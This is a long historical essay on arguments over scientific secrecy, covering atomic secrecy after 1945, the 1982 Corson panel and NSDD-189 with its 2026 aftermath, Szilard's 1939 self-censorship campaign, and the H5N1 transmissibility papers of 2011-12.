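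An official from the project's Declassification Office accused the Pennsylvania group of having seen secret reports. William Stephens, who led the group, answered that "implosion" was in the dictionary. William Parsons, a naval officer who had worked on the bomb, suspected that they had tested their guesses on friends from Los Alamos. Nobody could rule that out, so the experiment may have been flawed. At most, it showed that outsiders could find the idea. Los Alamos had needed a major research effort to make implosion work, and a rival who read the group's book would have had to repeat most of it.

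### Knowing that a bomb works

In a statement that TIME printed in October 1945, the Atomic Scientists of Chicago said the greatest secret about the atomic bomb had been "the fact that it was possible to develop it successfully". Hogness thought Germany might have tried a hundred times harder if its leaders had known this. Before Hiroshima, a few project scientists had suggested never using the bomb, partly so that other countries would assume the project had failed.

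The Soviet case is a poor test of this claim because Stalin had other sources. A spy in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). When Truman told Stalin about a terrible new weapon in July 1945, Stalin seemed unimpressed, probably because he already knew. But Hiroshima made him willing to spend more. He ordered a crash programme and gave Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, anything he asked for.

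The Chicago scientists also said that the Smyth report had given away "the most essential secret" by showing which routes led to a bomb. Their statement implies that this information had been worth hiding until the government published it.

### How soon other countries would have one

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin compares earlier American forecasts of when this would happen. The table gives several of them, along with the Chicago scientists' estimate for other countries in general.

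| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Scientists of Chicago | October 1945 | 1947 to 1950 |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | about 1951 |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | about 1951 |
| Central Intelligence Agency | September 1948 | probably 1953, at the earliest 1950 |

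The campaigning scientists predicted the date of the first Soviet bomb much more accurately than Groves did. The Chicago group's range was wide but included the right year. Oppenheimer, however, wrote in 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", and later admitted that this was a bad guess.

Gordin thinks the physicists were right partly by luck. They believed the physics was the hard part and that Soviet physicists could do it. Groves believed the hard part was industry, and he was correct that uranium shortages and ruined factories would slow the Soviet project most. He did not foresee that Stalin would overcome these obstacles by force, diverting a poor country's economy to the bomb and taking industrial equipment from Central and Eastern Europe.

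### Spies, uranium and factories

The Soviet test also came after years of espionage, so it doesn't show how fast Soviet scientists could have built a bomb unaided. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team who moved to Los Alamos in 1944, gave Soviet intelligence key information on implosion. Kurchatov then chose the American route, according to The New York Review of Books.

Nobody knows with much confidence how much time this saved. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that Soviet scientists did not entirely trust the stolen information and repeated all the work, and that most of the labour in building a nuclear weapon goes into producing the fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that explodes. The spies sent some information about those processes, but Soviet engineers had to work out most of it on their own. Fuchs seems to have known little about producing plutonium.

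Scientific information, whether given or stolen, speeds up a bomb project only if the project is waiting for it. In September 1945 Groves estimated that the Soviet Union would need three years for the science and five, with a major effort, for the industrial problems. If a country can do both at once, it needs five years, and receiving the finished science saves no time. Hogness made this argument when he said that giving away basic fission science might not bring a foreign bomb forward by "one day". If engineers can't design the factories until the scientists have finished, the country needs eight years, and receiving the science saves three. Soviet physicists had begun the science in the middle of the war, so there was less work left for outside information to speed up.

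Groves did have an effective way of slowing the Soviet project, which was to control uranium ore rather than ideas. A trust he directed controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo. The Soviet Union had to find its own in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia, where prisoners worked the mines. Uranium turned out to be fairly plentiful, so controlling the ore could only delay the Soviet project.

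Wellerstein argues that the two sides also disagreed about what secrecy was for. The scientists judged it as a way to keep the bomb from others for ever, which was bound to fail because physicists anywhere can study nature. Well-informed generals such as Groves wanted secrecy to make a rival's bomb slower and more expensive to build. Some secrecy was reasonable for that purpose, since industrial know-how takes a long time to reinvent. Even Hogness accepted secrecy for "the detonating mechanism of the bomb", although Fuchs had already given away roughly that information.

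### Slower science and false security

Fermi warned that unless research was free, the United States would "lose its superiority in scientific pursuit". Hogness said that wartime scientists had mostly been technicians, applying knowledge that earlier researchers had gained by discussing their hunches freely. If secrecy stopped such discussion, there would be less new knowledge to apply.

This claim is hard to test because nobody can count the ideas that secrecy prevented. Officials also released work on instruments, particle accelerators, medical studies and most of the chemical elements between 1946 and 1948, according to Galison (2010), in *Secrecy in Three Acts*. They withheld the properties of the elements from thorium to plutonium, which mattered most for bombs and reactors, so the damage was probably worst in that part of nuclear science.

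The claim about false security has better evidence. American officials, soldiers and scientists had broadly agreed that 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb, and Houghton notes that they were wrong by almost four years. Gordin found that people with more access to secret information tended to make worse forecasts. Agencies could not pool what they knew, and most forecasters did not know that Groves had cornered the uranium supply. Groves knew more than anyone about Soviet spying, yet he seems to have left it out of his estimates.

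### International control

The campaigners did not think that publishing physics would be enough to make anyone safe. TIME's *In a Locked Room* quotes four Oak Ridge scientists who compared future nuclear powers to two men in a locked room, each pointing a loaded machine gun at the other. A better gun or more cartridges would not help, because whoever fired first would win. Oppenheimer proposed a ban on making bombs, compulsory exchanges of scientists and students, and a joint commission of nations to develop peaceful uses of atomic energy.

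In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written for the American government, recommended that an international authority control uranium and thorium instead of information. People can hide a formula easily, but not thousands of tons of ore or the plants that process it. Because materials were the bottleneck in building a bomb, the case for secrecy was weaker and inspection looked practical.

The Soviet Union would not accept conditions in the plan that the United States put to the United Nations. It proposed a ban on all atomic weapons, which the United States refused, and the talks stalled.

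The scientists correctly predicted an arms race. It is much less clear that openness would have prevented it. Hogness wanted the United States to release its basic nuclear science as a first gesture of goodwill. But if Soviet physicists already knew most of that science, as he believed, releasing it would have given Stalin little reason to trust the United States.

### What Congress passed

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, and on 1 January 1947 a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army. The scientists had won civilian control, although Congress added a committee through which the armed forces could advise the commission.

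The scientists lost the fight over secrecy. In McMahon's original bill, a section called "Dissemination of Information" guaranteed that basic scientific findings would reach libraries and journals. During the hearings this became "Control of Information", and Galison writes that scientists protested in vain. The Act created the legal category "restricted data", which covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material for power, unless the commission released it. Most earlier secrecy laws had protected information that the government produced, but lawyers could read this one as covering a physicist's private calculations from the moment they were written, an idea later known as "born secret".

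Under the law, anyone who disclosed restricted data intending to harm the United States or help a foreign nation could face life imprisonment or death. Someone who had only "reason to believe" that a disclosure would have either effect could get 20 years. The maximum sentence in the bill that scientists had defeated was ten years. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied in Washington, called the new bill "terrible but not as bad as it might have been", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*. James Newman, who had been counsel to McMahon's committee, thought Congress had acted out of "tribal fear" of losing the secret.

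Fuchs's arrest in 1950 strengthened that fear. Because spies had stolen ideas, politicians concluded that ideas must be what mattered, although the Soviet project had spent most of its effort on materials and factories. The government seldom tested the limits of "restricted data". In 1979 it got a temporary order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that a campaigner had pieced together from available sources. Appeal judges were sceptical, and the government abandoned the case before they ruled.

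### Why the scientists campaigned

The scientists had reasons to oppose the May-Johnson bill on principle, to protect their professional freedom and to avoid an arms race, so their opposition alone doesn't show which reason mattered most.

Oppenheimer gave the best statement of principle on 2 November 1945, in a speech to his former colleagues that the Los Alamos laboratory republished as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023). He said the deeper reason for resisting secrecy, beyond its inconvenience, was that it "strikes at the very root of what science is, and what it is for". He thought nobody could be a scientist without believing it "of the highest value to share your knowledge". This is close to Merton's communalism, and because Oppenheimer was speaking to other scientists, he was not simply flattering the profession in front of outsiders. Yet he had found the May-Johnson bill acceptable a few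 weeks earlier. He also said in the speech that the United States should not decide the question of secrecy alone, so he was not calling for immediate publication.

The scientists clearly cared about their professional freedom too. Hogness complained that heavy penalties would keep researchers in "peonage", and insisted that no "non-scientific agency" could restrict what scientists said about pure science. Such demands are unsurprising from people who might go to prison under the bill. But scientists also asked for an international authority over their own field, which suggests they wanted more than to be left alone. Oppenheimer criticised colleagues who wanted to hand the bombs to the United Nations and "get back to physics and chemistry".

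Fear of an arms race best explains that demand. In a statement held by the Gilder Lehrman Collection, the Association of Manhattan District Scientists warned that secrecy would lead to "a world of suspicion, fear and even panic". This fear also explains why people who had accepted secrecy during the war against Nazi Germany opposed it afterward, since they thought it would help bring on another war even though it had helped win the last one.

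The scientists' belief in openness had limits. TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported that some American scientists talked of breaking Army security rules to force a showdown. British scientists secretly circulated a letter threatening to defy the Official Secrets Act, and TIME reported that Winston Churchill wanted the law used against them with "utmost vigor". The campaigners in Washington relied instead on testimony, petitions and the press. Fuchs and Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, handed over secrets at great personal risk, but they were not practising scientific openness, because they gave the secrets to one government without telling their colleagues.

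The Pennsylvania scientists had the best chance to defy the censors because they were not bound by any secrecy agreement in early 1946. They told reporters that the Army would be "exceeding their authority" if it objected to their book. Then they submitted the manuscript voluntarily, and when Groves insisted, they cut the passage on bomb design. They asked only for a letter clearing them of suspicion, which Groves declined to write. The book appeared in late 1948, when its contents were out of date. Around the same time, Robert Vought, who had worked on it as a graduate student, had to account for his involvement at a hearing on his security clearance.

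## How scientists build arguments against secrecy

In 1945 the atomic scientists argued that there was no secret to keep, but within a year Congress passed a law with harsher secrecy rules than the bill the scientists had defeated. Scientists did better in the 1980s, when the Defense Department tried to restrict research that the government had never classified. In August 1982 the department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optics meeting in San Diego. Federal agencies had paid for the work. The department objected that some of the papers described optical technologies used in laser communication, which had possible military uses, and that scientists from the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe were attending.

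A National Academy of Sciences panel was already studying the problem. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, led the panel, whose members came from science, industry and government. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), came out in September. The panel quoted Frank Carlucci, the deputy defense secretary, who thought the Soviets were exploiting scientific exchanges in a "highly orchestrated, centrally directed effort" to gather military technology. It recommended leaving nearly all university research unrestricted.

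### Drawing a line around science

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the panel's report as a case study of how scientists defend themselves. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) asked how scientists distinguish science from other activities in practice and what they gain by it, whereas philosophers had long tried to find what really separates them. He defined boundary-work as marking some other activity as "non-science" by attributing selected characteristics to the practitioners, methods, knowledge, values or organisation of science.

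His first example was John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in London and wanted more public support for science. Tyndall competed for authority with the clergy and with engineers. The clergy claimed that prayer had cured the Prince of Wales of typhoid in 1871, and Tyndall encouraged a proposal to test prayer by comparing death rates at a hospital before and after a national day of prayer. He described science as factual and useful when he argued against the clergy. But engineers were even more useful, and many Britons thought that steam engines and telegraphs owed nothing to scientists, so Tyndall described science as pure theory when he compared it with engineering.

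According to Gieryn, scientists use boundary-work to extend their authority into fields claimed by others, to shut out rivals, or to protect their independence. Anatomists in Edinburgh shut out the phrenologists, who judged character from the shape of the skull. To protect their independence, scientists distinguish those who produce knowledge from those who use it, so that blame for harmful uses falls on the users. Gieryn thought the 1982 panel had done this.

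### The panel's four arguments

The panel began by separating university science from technology. It argued that universities create and share knowledge for its own sake, and that the knowledge scientists exchange openly is about nature, which a factory can't use directly to make hardware.

It then argued that universities were a small part of the problem. The panel accepted that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of American technology, that its intelligence services had become more interested in universities, and that some exchange visitors had strayed well beyond their agreed fields. But it blamed most of the losses on legal purchases of equipment, espionage, illegal trading and transfers through other countries.

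Its third argument was that controls would do harm. Scientists would avoid militarily sensitive fields, which would hurt American weapons research. Americans would lose contact with Soviet work in fields such as plasma physics, where the Soviets were strong. Scientists would find it harder to check one another's results, and new discoveries would take longer to reach industry and the armed forces.

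Finally, the panel argued that staying ahead, a policy it called "security by accomplishment", would make the United States safer than trying to hide what it knew. This required well-equipped laboratories, but the panel pointed out that inflation-adjusted federal funding for university research had levelled off about 15 years earlier.

The panel did not ask for complete openness. It accepted classification for government-supported work that would soon lead to military products, and it recognised a small "gray area" in which milder restrictions might be justified. Research could fall into this area only if it involved a technology that met all four of these conditions:

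- The technology is developing quickly, and basic science soon finds an application.
- It has direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- The Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Even then, the government could only keep nationals of certain countries off a project and take 60 days to ask for changes to a manuscript, and the researchers would still be free to publish.

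### One boundary, drawn two ways

Gieryn noticed that the panel sharply distinguished basic from applied research when it wanted to keep controls away from universities, but blurred the distinction when it wanted to remind legislators of the value of science. It then stressed that technological progress depended on university research. It even observed that in many fields "the distinction between basic and applied research was becoming less relevant".

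Gieryn acknowledged that the two claims can both be true, because basic knowledge can lead to products over time. He refused to accuse the panel of "bad faith". Science is both pure and applied, and he thought that treating scientists' descriptions of it as inventions would assume a gullible public and a cynical profession. In his view, the conflicting demands on scientists give them several accurate ways to describe their work, and their interests affect which one they use. Mulkay had made a similar argument about Merton's norms, but Gieryn was more willing to accept that the descriptions were accurate.

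The panel had to explain why open communication would help American science so much and Soviet weapons so little, when Soviet scientists could read the same journals. It answered that the Soviets probably couldn't turn the science into military benefits quickly. That may have been right, but the case for openness then depends on how much secrecy controls would slow each side.

Suppose, using invented units, that American military technology improves by 10 a year and Soviet technology by 7, of which 1 comes from open American science. The American lead grows by 3 a year. Perfect controls would cut the Soviet figure to 6. If they also cut the American figure to 9.5, the lead would grow by 3.5 a year, and secrecy would be worthwhile. If they cut it to 8, the lead would grow by only 2. Security by accomplishment is the better policy whenever controls would slow the United States more than its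 rival. The panel's claim that universities leaked little mattered because it meant even modest harm to American research would outweigh the benefit of controls.

### The directive of 1985

The report did not settle the matter at once. In February 1983 *Science* reported that the Reagan administration was reviewing how to control the publication of sensitive but unclassified papers, and Gieryn took this as a sign that boundary-work can fail. But on 21 September 1985 the administration adopted National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which exempted most university science from such controls. The directive, titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, cites the Corson panel's finding that open fundamental research had contributed little to Soviet gains. It also warns that a more significant problem might develop as universities worked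 more closely with government and industry.

Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires the government to control federally funded research at universities and laboratories, it must do so by classifying the research, preferably before awarding the grant. Agencies may not otherwise restrict how scientists conduct or report the research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

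This went further than the panel had asked, since the directive has no grey area. It also defines the boundary of science differently. Fundamental research includes both basic and applied work whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly", as distinct from industrial development, design and production. Protection therefore depends on whether scientists usually publish that kind of work, however dangerous it might be, and a field that stopped publishing could lose it.

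In an editorial that November, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, Physics Today called the directive a milestone and noted that scientists had "fought hard" for it. A warier article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, identified a loophole in the directive and its accompanying memorandum. The exception for statutes is wide because officials could use export controls, which rest on statutes, against scientific papers.

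### What the directive protects in 2026

The directive is still in force. *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), a review by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes how American export rules follow it. Researchers generally need no export licence to share with foreign colleagues any technology that arises from fundamental research, provided they intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions for commercial or security reasons. A university that lets a sponsor veto papers may therefore need licences before some foreign students can work on the project. This gives universities a practical reason to insist on publishing.

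In August 2025 the Defense Department released guidance reaffirming the 1985 directive, according to COGR (2025), an association of research universities. The guidance told officials to avoid reviewing papers before publication unless a law or regulation required it. In 2026 the department, by then renamed the Department of War, issued new rules for judging research proposals. The Department of War (2026) still uses the directive's definition of fundamental research, but it will not fund universities to do such research with organisations on any of thirteen lists, which include Chinese military companies and sanctioned firms. Congress had written the ban into law for one of these lists, and the department extended it to the rest by memorandum. The extension is harder to reconcile with the directive, which allows exceptions only for statutes.

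Scientists with recent co-authors at a listed organisation may have to take steps to reduce the risk, though the department says co-authorship alone is no reason to refuse a grant. The government has largely left scientists free to publish their results but has restricted whom they can do research with.

Those restrictions tightened during 2026. In August the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) said that American research "remains open" and proposed automated vetting of grant applications. Its section on research security does not mention the 1985 directive. The same month the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to investigate their ties with China, Russia and Iran or risk losing federal money, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of Aug 24, 2026* (2026). Peck (2026) reported in *Academic institutions sever foreign research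 ties to comply with Pentagon order* that universities were cutting foreign ties by October to comply.

Research organisations have won some concessions. In its *Washington Update* (2026), APLU, an association of public universities, credits its lobbying with keeping the SAFE Research Act, a broader proposal, out of the defence law passed in December 2025. McKenzie (2026), in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*, reported on 4 December that the National Science Foundation had dropped some of its most controversial proposals. Research groups objected to what remained, partly by repeating the panel's argument from national advantage, that it would discourage collaborations that benefit the United States.

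Their opponents now dispute that universities are a small part of the problem. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, counts about 1,400 papers from two years that acknowledged Pentagon support and had Chinese collaborators. COGR noted doubts about the accuracy of the data behind such reports. Even an accurate count would not show how much China gained. Anyone could read the papers, so any extra gain from collaborating would have to come from the know-how that people pick up by working together, which particularly concerned the 1982 panel. A count of joint papers shows only how many opportunities there were to acquire that know-how.

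### Five arguments and the evidence they need

Scientists have used much the same arguments against secrecy since 1945, and several came up again in 2019, when OpenAI withheld a language model called GPT-2.

Scientists often argue that secrecy is pointless because others already know the result or soon will. To support this, they need to show how many other groups are close to the same result, how long they would take to reach it, and whether the delay matters. Proving that a secret will eventually get out does not rebut officials who, like Groves, only want to slow rivals down.

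Supporters of openness also question arguments made for their own side. In 2010 the journalist Glenn Greenwald said that technology would inevitably defeat government secrecy, whatever anyone thought of WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. Steven Aftergood disagreed in *National Security Secrecy* (2010), written for the Federation of American Scientists, which the atomic scientists had founded. He wrote that leaks seemed to be making governments tighten their rules, while ordinary political campaigning had led to the declassification of more than a billion pages since 1995.

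The best evidence that secrecy harms scientific progress would come from comparing similar research with and without restrictions, as economists did with DuPont's terms on engineered mice. But those terms governed access to materials, and a 60-day review of manuscripts might do less damage. To justify openness on security grounds, scientists would also have to compare how much secrecy harms research at home with how much it harms a rival's.

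One argument against secrecy is that it creates false security, because people who trust in it neglect better protection. This argument needs evidence that officials actually relaxed, and the overconfident American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb provide some. Supporters of strong security have made the same argument. *Science and Security at Risk*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology on the US Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, warns that badly designed procedures would provide "very little security" and could cripple American science.

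**Error-checking.** Science for Peace, a Canadian group, reported in the 1980s that American scientists distrusted unpublished work because it escaped criticism. This argument succeeds only if outsiders can and will check the work, and find mistakes that people with security clearances would miss. Jasanoff (2006), in *Transparency in Public Science*, points out that disclosure alone achieves little. American law requires factories to report their toxic emissions, but residents couldn't use the figures until specialist organisations interpreted them. Likewise, publishing a result that only three laboratories can test adds little checking if all three already have clearances.

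Scientists also claim the professional autonomy to decide for themselves what to publish. This is partly a claim about values, which evidence can't settle, and the US Constitution supports it to some extent. But scientists often add that they judge risks better than officials do, or that their self-discipline makes outside control unnecessary. They could support these two claims with a record of good decisions about dangerous work. Jasanoff doubts that old assurances about self-government are enough, because scientists now serve "too many purposes and too many masters" to call themselves disinterested.

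Of the arguments against secrecy, the appeal to autonomy most obviously serves scientists' own interests and is probably the least likely to persuade a defence official. This may be why the 1982 panel talked so much about national security.

### The other side's devices

People who defend state secrets in the United States and Britain have stock devices too. They produce long lists, describe what an enemy could or would do with a document, warn of grave consequences, and draw analogies. They also combine arguments from authority and ignorance by saying that the official has seen the intelligence and the critic has not, so the critic can't know that disclosure would be harmless. When judges accept such an argument, later officials can reuse it as a precedent.

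The dispute of the 1980s provides examples. The Pentagon's list of militarily critical technologies ran to about 700 pages, and part of it was classified, so some exporters could not read the rules they were meant to follow. Carlucci introduced his claim about the Soviets as "our considered view". In *What price security?*, Corson (1983) quoted Admiral Bobby Inman, who attributed the tension to the scientist's "desire" to publish and the government's "need" to protect information. This wording favors the government, though it sounds fair to both sides, because a need usually outweighs a desire.

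Scientists have used some of these devices themselves. The panel based its finding about Soviet sources partly on secret intelligence, and the National Academies kept a classified version of that part for readers with security clearances. Everyone else had to trust the panel's claim that universities leaked very little. But to test claims about security, the panel proposed that the government regularly count the restrictions it imposed on scientific communication. The count would at least show how often officials relied on warnings of harm.

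### When a self-serving argument is true

The physicists who forecast an early Soviet bomb in 1945 were right. The forecast strengthened their case against secrecy controls, which explains why they made it so publicly, but its accuracy depended on how long Soviet engineers needed to produce plutonium.

A writer's interests matter when nobody else can check the claim. Anyone could check the panel's claim that Soviet scientists were strong in plasma physics, but readers had to trust its account of secret intelligence, so they had reason to consider who was on the panel. People with a stake in the outcome are also likely to choose which truths to mention. But the panel conceded that campus research was moving closer to military technology, and that universities might come to offer better opportunities for obtaining it illegally. These concessions are fairly credible because they weakened the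 case for leaving universities alone, though the panel's government members may have insisted on them.

Scientists' arguments against secrecy are weak evidence of their motives. A scientist who believes that results belong to everyone and one who merely wants to be left alone would both tell a defence official that openness makes the country stronger, because the official cares about the country's strength. Even the foreign ties that universities cut in 2026 reveal little about what scientists believe, because administrators probably made most of those decisions, not the scientists who lost their collaborators.

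## When scientists themselves hold back dangerous results

In the spring of 1939, Leo Szilard tried to persuade physicists in four countries to keep their uranium experiments secret from Germany, though no government had asked him to. Yet in 1945 he lobbied Congress against atomic secrecy. A case like this can reveal more about scientists' motives than their arguments with defence officials, because a researcher who chooses to withhold a result may lose the credit for it. Scientists who share only for credit would be expected to publish even a dangerous result if a rival was about to.

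### Szilard's appeal in 1939

Physicists learned in January 1939 that a uranium nucleus can split, a process called fission. If each split nucleus released enough neutrons to split others, the resulting chain reaction might be used to generate power or to destroy a city. Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. He had patented his ideas, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and suggested in 1935 that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. The historian Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, found secrecy alien, and suspected he wanted the patent for money.

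When Szilard raised the matter with Enrico Fermi at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought fission was unlikely to release enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French research, to say that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed to restrict publication. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning his own fission experiments but not secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

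Fermi's and Szilard's groups at Columbia had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, then argued for delaying publication. Fermi believed that publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to hold the papers.

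Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to the French. Physicists would submit papers as usual, journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. The date of submission would prove who had been first, as a sealed note had done for Boyle. Two leading British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr and a rival team in Washington agreed to go along, although Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion.

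Joliot-Curie first replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", and then that he preferred to publish. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy for secrecy. His team also feared that others would publish first, and that losing priority would make it harder to raise money for nuclear power. They doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. Even if everyone did, they expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. They also thought an atomic bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They were right about the bombs physicists then imagined, which would have needed tons of natural uranium.

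An American press release also influenced the French by wrongly suggesting that the Washington team had already made the same discovery. The official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, instead blames a letter in the *Physical Review*, which the journal received before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart's explanation is probably better, because he had the cables and the recollections of Joliot-Curie's colleagues.

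Joliot-Curie's principles and his interests both favoured publishing, so his refusal doesn't show which mattered more. Szilard wanted the Americans to stay silent anyway. He argued that Joliot-Curie would then "have to come around", because the Americans could read French results without sharing their own. This assumed that the French wanted information more than credit, all of which would have gone to them. The group left the decision to Columbia's George Pegram, who concluded that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia papers went to print.

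The next French paper appeared on 22 April and estimated that each fission released three to four neutrons. It led George Thomson to warn the British government and led several German scientists to write to theirs. Weart calls the failure of Szilard's effort disastrous. But the paper alerted both sides, and by 1941 British optimism about a bomb was helping to persuade American officials to expand their own programme.

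### The committee of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while Americans mostly continued. Szilard asked the *Physical Review* to hold his own paper on how to build a reactor, and persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Szilard recognised that withholding work hurt a beginner more than it hurt him, and told the government's uranium committee that physicists who had not yet made a name for themselves should get some compensation, perhaps extra salary from a special fund. The only response he got was an admiral's suggestion that the scientists censor themselves.

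Anderson and Fermi had meanwhile found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could be used to slow neutrons in a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper, but he kept it secret after Pegram asked him too. German physicists later measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, though nobody can know, and German engineers would still have had to build the factories that later took up most of the Soviet effort. The carbon case is still the best evidence that physicists' silence achieved something.

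Holding back dangerous results also depends on scientists recognising the danger. In June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, at Berkeley, published their discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, because they had not seen its connection with fission. Louis Turner of Princeton had just agreed to delay a paper predicting that reactors could make plutonium. Scientists as far away as Britain protested against the Berkeley paper.

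By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was writing to journal editors on behalf of the National Research Council. Editors sent him fission papers they had doubts about. He circulated them to a subcommittee of six scientists, including himself, and told the editors whether to print them. The wider committee covered every field of possible military interest. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Ernest Lawrence told him that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". Smyth praised the scientists' "complete cooperation" and stressed that it was voluntary.

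The censorship was itself a clue to the secret research. According to TIME, the National Academy of Sciences announced it, and the *Physical Review* shrank from two issues a month to one. Soviet physicists noticed that prominent names had vanished from the journals and guessed why.

The authors still received credit for the papers they had withheld. In January and March 1941, Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues sent the *Physical Review* two letters on the discovery of plutonium. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes how the editor, John Tate, prepared 18 withheld papers for publication in 1946 after consulting the authors, who all agreed. Both plutonium letters appeared that April, and Seaborg and McMillan shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 1951.

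Tate also sought advice from Richard Tolman, who had led the Manhattan Project's committee on declassification. Tolman thought an official should check the papers, but told Tate that such an article was "the property of the author" and that he had no legal duty to ask anyone. This view of ownership is nearly the opposite of Merton's communalism, but here it was an argument for publishing.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

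H5N1 bird flu has killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from person to person. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, announced that he had made a strain that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use in place of people. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin, had reached a similar result by a different method. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

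The American government, which had funded both projects, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review the papers. Its members spent five and a half weeks on the review and exchanged hundreds of emails, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. They unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and the specific mutations. In a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), they called this unprecedented in the life sciences and compared their position with that of physicists in the 1940s. The recommendation was not binding. The government said it was working on a secure way to give the missing details to people who legitimately needed them.

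Fouchier and Kawaoka defended their work as safe and important, but in January 2012 they and 37 colleagues agreed to stop experiments that made H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, at first for 60 days. *Science* and *Nature* also delayed publication. The researchers lost time but little credit, because they had already finished the disputed experiments and the leading competitors stopped together.

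The researchers argued for publishing because public health officials could use the details. Kawaoka told the board that viruses already in circulation needed very few mutations to spread between ferrets, so people monitoring wild strains would benefit from knowing which mutations to look for. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes that every mutation in Fouchier's virus already existed in some natural strain, though no single strain had them all.

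The World Health Organization brought together 22 people in February, including the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security, they read the complete and shortened papers and concluded that removing details would not work. No system existed for deciding who could see the details or for keeping them confidential once many laboratories had them, and laws differed between countries. The researchers had also used well-known methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. The group preferred full publication, after a campaign to explain the research to the public and a safety review.

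The NSABB met again in March to consider revised papers, new unpublished data and a classified briefing. Its members unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. He had put an H5N1 gene into the milder 2009 swine flu virus, and the resulting virus killed no ferrets, according to a New York Times report quoted by the blog emptywheel. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some corrections.

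The NSABB members who voted on Fouchier's paper disagreed about its dangers and benefits. According to the board's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought his mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought they did, and that the paper could help someone misuse the research soon. The majority also thought the mutations would help surveillance, while the minority warned that viruses in the wild might evolve differently and that focusing on laboratory mutations could distract the people monitoring wild viruses.

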